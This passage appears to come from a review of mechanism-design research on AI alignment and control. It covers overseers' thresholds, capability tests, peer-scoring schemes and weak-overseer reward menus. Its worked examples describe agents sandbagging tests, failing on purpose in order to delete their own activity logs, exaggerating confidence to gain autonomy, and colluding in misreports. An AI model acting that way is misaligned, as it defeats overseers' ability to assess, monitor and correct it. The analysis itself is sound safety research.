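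The result rules out only perfect achievement of all three goals. If the reward for autonomy is small, the exaggeration may be small too, but it is then harder to detect. The number of observations an overseer needs grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration, so detecting a bias of one percentage point takes about a hundred times as many as detecting one of ten points. Lovén and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the overseer's best rule is a sharp threshold, which encourages exaggeration.

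They tested their predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment that chose the best of several outputs from a language model, and repeated it with two other model families. They found that all five hypotheses held, but warn that their method overstates the largest effects. Because the experiment selected outputs rather than training a model, the evidence that training produces the exaggeration comes mainly from their mathematics. They prove that, for policies whose reports follow a bell curve or a similar symmetric distribution, policy-gradient training does not settle on honest reports when approval has any value to the agent.

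RLCR avoids the conflict because the stated confidence affects the reward only through the score. That would change if a developer used the same confidence to decide which answers to show users and then rewarded the model for answers shown. Lovén and colleagues identify two remedies, commitment and role separation, which both keep helpfulness and calibration but give up full autonomy.

Appeals would need the same precaution. The August proposal suggests using stated probabilities to decide where to send the most expensive judges. If a higher stated probability made careful review more likely, and careful review made success more likely, agents would have a reason to overstate their chances. Choosing some appeals for careful review at random would weaken that incentive but not remove it.

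## Rewarding agents whose aims and abilities are unknown

Most of the schemes so far assume that the agent cares only about the reward it is given. But training may leave an agent with other aims, and developers may not know what those aims are or how capable the agent is. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) ask what a designer can still achieve by adding rewards on top of such aims. Their paper is purely theoretical, and they mark it as preliminary.

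### Aims, abilities and reports

An agent's type is everything the designer doesn't know about it: the actions it can carry out, how much it values each outcome, and what it believes and can find out about the world. "Values" need not imply feelings, because the theory needs only consistent choices. The designer has a list of the possible types and their probabilities, but doesn't know which one it faces. Events then run as follows:

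1. The agent reports a type.
2. The designer's program recommends a plan for that type and sets a reward for each action.
3. The agent privately learns something about the situation, such as where the bug in a program is.
4. The agent acts, and receives its own value for the outcome plus the reward.

A report can be any behaviour that affects how the designer later treats the agent, including test scores, interviews and conduct during a trial period. An agent that deliberately fails a test of its abilities (sandbagging) is therefore making a false report.

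Some false reports are impossible because agents can hide ability but not fake it. For example, a strong model can fail a hard programming test on purpose, but a weak model cannot pass it. Bergemann and colleagues specify which other types each type of agent can pass for.

### Honesty and obedience together

The designer wants the agent to report its type honestly and then follow the plan for that type. It is not enough to check these two requirements separately. Suppose a strong coding agent can delete the logs of its own activity, and values doing so at 4. Agents that pass a hard test earn 3 for fixing a bug, and the designer forbids them to delete logs. Agents that fail earn 2 for describing the bug, and the designer sets no rule about logs because weak agents can't delete them. The strong agent then has these options:

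| Test result | Follows the plan | Deletes the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 3 | Forbidden |
| Fails on purpose | 2 | 4 |

The agent gains by failing the test and then deleting the logs. Failing doesn't help if it then follows the plan, and it cannot delete the logs if it passes. To prevent the agent from combining the two, the designer can forbid every action outside the recommended plan, whatever the agent reports. In the theory, a forbidden action has a reward of minus infinity. Honest, obedient agents lose nothing, because they never take those actions.

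Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer need only consider schemes in which agents report their types honestly and follow recommendations. If a more complicated scheme leads each type to behave in a certain way, a program could ask for the agent's type and recommend that behaviour directly.

### Which behaviours rewards can produce

Suppose an agent can act alone or ask a human first. It may be bold or cautious, and each type can imitate the other.

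| Type | Value of acting alone | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5 | 1 |
| Cautious | 3 | 2 |

If the designer wants the bold agent to act alone and the cautious one to ask, any reward for asking between 1 and 4 will work. But the designer may trust the cautious agent more and want the reverse. No reward for asking will achieve that, because the bold agent will ask only if the reward is at least 4, and the cautious agent will act alone only if it is at most 1.

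The reason is that the agents' own values total 1 + 3 = 4 under the second assignment, but would total 5 + 2 = 7 if the two types exchanged behaviours. They would also exchange rewards, which leaves the total reward unchanged. Whatever the rewards are, the two types would therefore gain 3 between them, so at least one must prefer the other's behaviour and reward to its own.

The general condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Let a(t) be the behaviour assigned to type t, and let U_t be the value that type t places on a behaviour. For every cycle of types t₁, t₂, …, t_K, with t_{K+1} = t₁, the following must hold:

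Σ [U_{t_k}(a(t_k)) − U_{t_k}(a(t_{k+1}))] ≥ 0.

In other words, no cycle of types could gain in total if each type copied the next one's behaviour. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) credits the result to Rochet (1987) and gives the same reason, that payments cancel when the requirements are added around a cycle.

Checking every pair of types is not enough, because three types can gain in total by exchanging behaviours even when no two can. Suppose three types form a cycle, and each values the next type's behaviour 1 more than its own and the previous type's behaviour 2 less than its own. Any two types would lose 1 in total by swapping behaviours, but all three would gain 3 in total if each took the next type's behaviour.

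If no cycle gains, suitable rewards exist, and the proof shows how to find them. An arrow runs from each type to every type it can pass for, labelled with how much more the first type values the second type's behaviour than the second type does. Each type's payoff, including its reward, is set to the largest total along any path of arrows starting from it, which is finite because no cycle has a positive total. The reward for each type's behaviour is this payoff minus the value the type itself places on that behaviour.

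Bergemann and colleagues extend this to agents that learn something after reporting. The designer first checks for cycles among the things an agent might learn, then for cycles among types, allowing for agents that misreport and then choose whatever action suits them best. A computer can check one proposed behaviour efficiently, but finding the best one may be much harder.

Limits on false reports help the designer, because a cycle matters only if each type in it can imitate the next. Suppose the bold agent is also more capable and can pass a test that the cautious agent can't. The designer can now achieve the assignment that was impossible before, by giving a reward of 5 to agents that pass the test and then ask first, and letting agents that fail act alone for no reward. The bold agent gets 1 + 5 = 6 by being honest and 5 by failing on purpose. The cautious agent would prefer to ask first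 and get 2 + 5 = 7, but it can't pass the test.

### Loops of states and cycles of types

This argument closely parallels potential-based shaping. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop of states cancel, leaving only what the agent earns from the task. Similarly, the designer's rewards around a cycle of types cancel, leaving only the agents' own values. Both arguments rely on a potential, a function that assigns a number to each state or type.

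A cycle of types is only a comparison of what several possible agents would each prefer. No agent travels around it collecting rewards, unlike the loop ridden by an agent such as Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. The condition therefore does not rule out profitable loops in the environment, and if the assigned behaviour is to circle in a lagoon, the rewards may successfully produce it.

The designer's aim also differs. In shaping, the designer wants to leave the best policy unchanged, so any potential is safe. Here the designer wants to change what agents do, as with the road toll that Garrido-Merchán contrasts with shaping, and the condition identifies which changes are possible.

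### When a test of ability helps

Bergemann and colleagues study sandbagging in a simple setting where a job needs some amount of money between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The agent learns the amount but wants to spend b more, where b is its bias. The designer can't check how much the job needed and can only cap the agent's spending. If the designer knew the bias, the best cap would be 1 − b, or the most the agent is able to spend if that is lower. A tighter cap prevents more overspending but leaves too little for the most expensive jobs.

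In the table, a weaker agent can spend at most 0.8 and a stronger one at most 1, and the two are equally likely.

| How bias varies with ability | Best cap for the weaker agent | Best cap for the stronger agent | What the designer can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | One cap of about 0.71 for both |
| Falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | Both best caps |

When bias rises with ability, the stronger agent would fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap. The designer's best option is then to ignore the test, and the average squared error rises from about 0.042 to 0.047. When bias falls with ability, the stronger agent has no reason to pretend to be weak and the weaker one can't pretend to be strong, so testing works as well as knowing each agent's type. If bias rises and then falls with ability, the best scheme gives some types the same cap and relaxes it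 for the most capable.

Bergemann and colleagues compare such caps with the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which tie deployment to capability tests. But the negative result depends on the designer having only permissions to offer. Under their general condition, a designer who could also reward the stronger agent for passing the test could impose the tighter cap, just as the bold agent accepted having to ask. This works only if the agent still values the reward after training.

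### Scoring agents on each other's reports

When the designer can't check a report directly, another agent's report may help. In an example adapted from Bergemann and colleagues, a system has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, two agents both see a green light. If it is unsafe, one of them, chosen at random, sees red and the other sees green. The human wants both agents to go ahead only if the system is safe, but each agent values going ahead at 1 whichever light it sees.

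An agent that sees red knows that the other sees green. An agent that sees green believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other does too. Each report therefore implies a prediction about the other agent's report, which the designer can reward with a proper scoring rule. The squared-error version gives these scores:

| Own report | Other agent reports green | Other agent reports red |
|---|---|---|
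| Green | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Red | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that sees green expects 5/9 for reporting green and 1/3 for reporting red. One that sees red gets 1 for reporting red and 7/9 for reporting green. Honest reporting earns 2/9 more in both cases. The program then tells both agents to go ahead only if both reported green, and forbids anything else. It also subtracts 1 from the reward for going ahead, so the agents gain nothing by misreporting to get permission.

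Bergemann and colleagues prove that this kind of scheme can produce any behaviour the agents are capable of, as long as no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the others. The proof assumes that rewards have no upper limit and that the designer doesn't mind how large they are. When types differ in what they value, the weight on the score must be at least M/δ, where M is the most an agent could otherwise gain by misreporting and δ measures how far apart the types' beliefs are. If one type puts the chance of a green report at 66% and another at 67%, δ is 0.0002, so preventing a gain of 1 requires a weight of at least 5,000. A training algorithm that rescales rewards, such as GRPO, could remove much of the effect of such a large weight.

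The designer must also know what each type believes about the others. Even then, honest reporting is only one possible equilibrium. In the safety check, one agent could always report red and the other always green. If only one of them changed its reports, it would gain nothing, and the agents would never go ahead, even when the system was safe. Bergemann and colleagues leave preventing collusion to later work.

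A related method has some experimental support. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), cited by Bergemann and colleagues, ranked language models' answers by how well each one predicted other models' answers. Training on these rankings recovered most of the accuracy that a model had lost through earlier training to deceive. Qiu and colleagues used another model to estimate the predictions, rather than assuming that the designer knows the models' beliefs.

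### Rewards that depend on another agent's action

The designer can also make one agent's reward depend on what another agent does. Suppose two agents each choose a number that should match a value only they can see. One wants its number to be 0.5 above the value, and the other wants its number to be 0.5 below. The designer knows that the biases are opposite but not how large they are.

In this case, Bergemann and colleagues' formula simplifies to a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two numbers. If the penalty is 4.5 times that square, the agents end up 0.05 above and 0.05 below the right value. A larger penalty brings them closer, so the designer can make the remaining error as small as they like.

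This works because opposite biases cancel. If the biases were 0.5 and 0.3 in the same direction, the same penalty would lead the agents to choose numbers 0.41 and 0.39 too high, so they would nearly agree on a wrong answer. The general formula can handle biases that are not exactly opposite, but only if they pull in opposite directions and the designer knows a rule for calculating one agent's bias from the other's. Bergemann and colleagues leave the case of unrelated biases open.

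### A weak overseer choosing among rewards

In their last application, a weak AI system oversees a stronger one. The overseer can't tell what the right action is, but it can detect the stronger agent's bias b, perhaps by reading its reasoning. The overseer may also have a bias w. The designer can give it one of three powers:

- It can approve the agent's use or impose a fixed default action.
- It can restrict the agent to a range of actions.
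- It can set a reward for every action.

With the third power, the overseer can subtract 2(b − w) for each unit of action. This replaces the agent's bias with the overseer's own, so the squared error is always w². Giving the overseer more control therefore doesn't always help the human.

The table shows the average squared error when the overseer's bias is 0.1, the agent's bias is either 0 or 0.3, and the right action is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If this overseer can only approve or reject, it approves both kinds of agent.

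| Chance that the agent is biased | Approve or reject | Restrict the range | Set rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0045 | 0.0057 | 0.0100 |
| 10% | 0.0090 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| 20% | 0.0180 | 0.0148 | 0.0100 |

Bergemann and colleagues then show that the designer can remove the remaining error by limiting the overseer to a menu of reward schedules, each of which corrects one possible bias of the agent. The overseer picks the schedule for the bias it claims to have detected. Every schedule also permits two extreme actions, such as 1.8 and −0.8 when the right action lies between 0 and 1. The rewards are set so that the agent prefers these actions only if the overseer has picked the wrong schedule.

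If an overseer that wants higher actions understates the agent's bias by 0.1, the agent chooses an action of 1.8 whenever the right action is above 0.9. The overseer dislikes this more than it likes the small shift it wanted, so it does best by reporting the bias correctly. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

The theory assumes that the overseer measures the agent's bias exactly, and the menu is sensitive to mistakes in that measurement. If the overseer accidentally understates the bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action 5% of the time and the average squared error is about 0.036. An overseer with a bias of 0.1 that made the same mistake while setting rewards freely would cause a squared error of only 0.0225. Permitting a harmful action as a threat would be a serious risk with a real system.

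These results also assume that an agent's aims are fixed and that its whole task is a single choice. Training can change an agent's aims, and a designer may revise the rewards after seeing what the agent does. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for these changes requires a dynamic theory.

### When part of the work goes unmeasured

In all these applications, the designer can base rewards on exactly what the agent did, but often a designer can measure only part of the work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers may then spend more time on the basic skills that the tests measure and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance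 rating.

In the model, an agent puts effort t₁ into a measured task and t₂ into an unmeasured one. It receives a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each unit of measured performance, and chooses its efforts to maximise its pay minus its private cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer gets a benefit B from both tasks. The best bonus maximises B − C, minus a cost for the risk that noisy measurements impose on the agent. Without that last cost, the formula for the best bonus is

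α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂.

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of effort on each task. C₁₂/C₂₂ is how many units of effort the agent cuts from the unmeasured task for each unit it adds to the measured one.

Suppose a unit of measured effort is worth 10 and a unit of unmeasured effort is worth 12, and the agent's private cost is ½(t₁² + t₂²) + kt₁t₂ − 50(t₁ + t₂). Because of the last term, the agent does some of both tasks even without a bonus. Each extra unit of measured effort displaces k units of unmeasured effort, so the best bonus is 10 − 12k. The last two columns show how much each bonus changes the total surplus, B − C, compared with a fixed wage.

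| Unmeasured effort displaced (k) | Best bonus | Change with the best bonus | Change with a bonus of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | +50 | +50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | +10.7 | −13.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −127.8 |

With no displacement, the employer should pay the full value of measured work. When k is 0.8, a fixed wage is almost as good as the best bonus, and paying the full value does great harm. When k is above about 0.83, the best bonus is negative. These results hold even without measurement noise, though noise makes the best bonus for a risk-averse agent smaller still.

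Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a building contractor who can shift effort freely between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and working carefully, which the owner can't. If the job is worthless without some careful work, a fixed price is best, because any bonus for finishing on time would make the contractor put all its effort into speed.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this theory to AI alignment. The theory gives a reason to reward measurable results only weakly, even when the measurements are accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offer strong incentives only to the first.

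A fixed wage works in their model because the agent will do a reasonable amount of good work without a bonus. An agent that starts with random behaviour and learns only from rewards won't do this, so a weak reward may teach it very little. A language model fits this assumption better because it can already write clear and careful answers before reinforcement learning begins, and strong rewards for something else can displace those habits.
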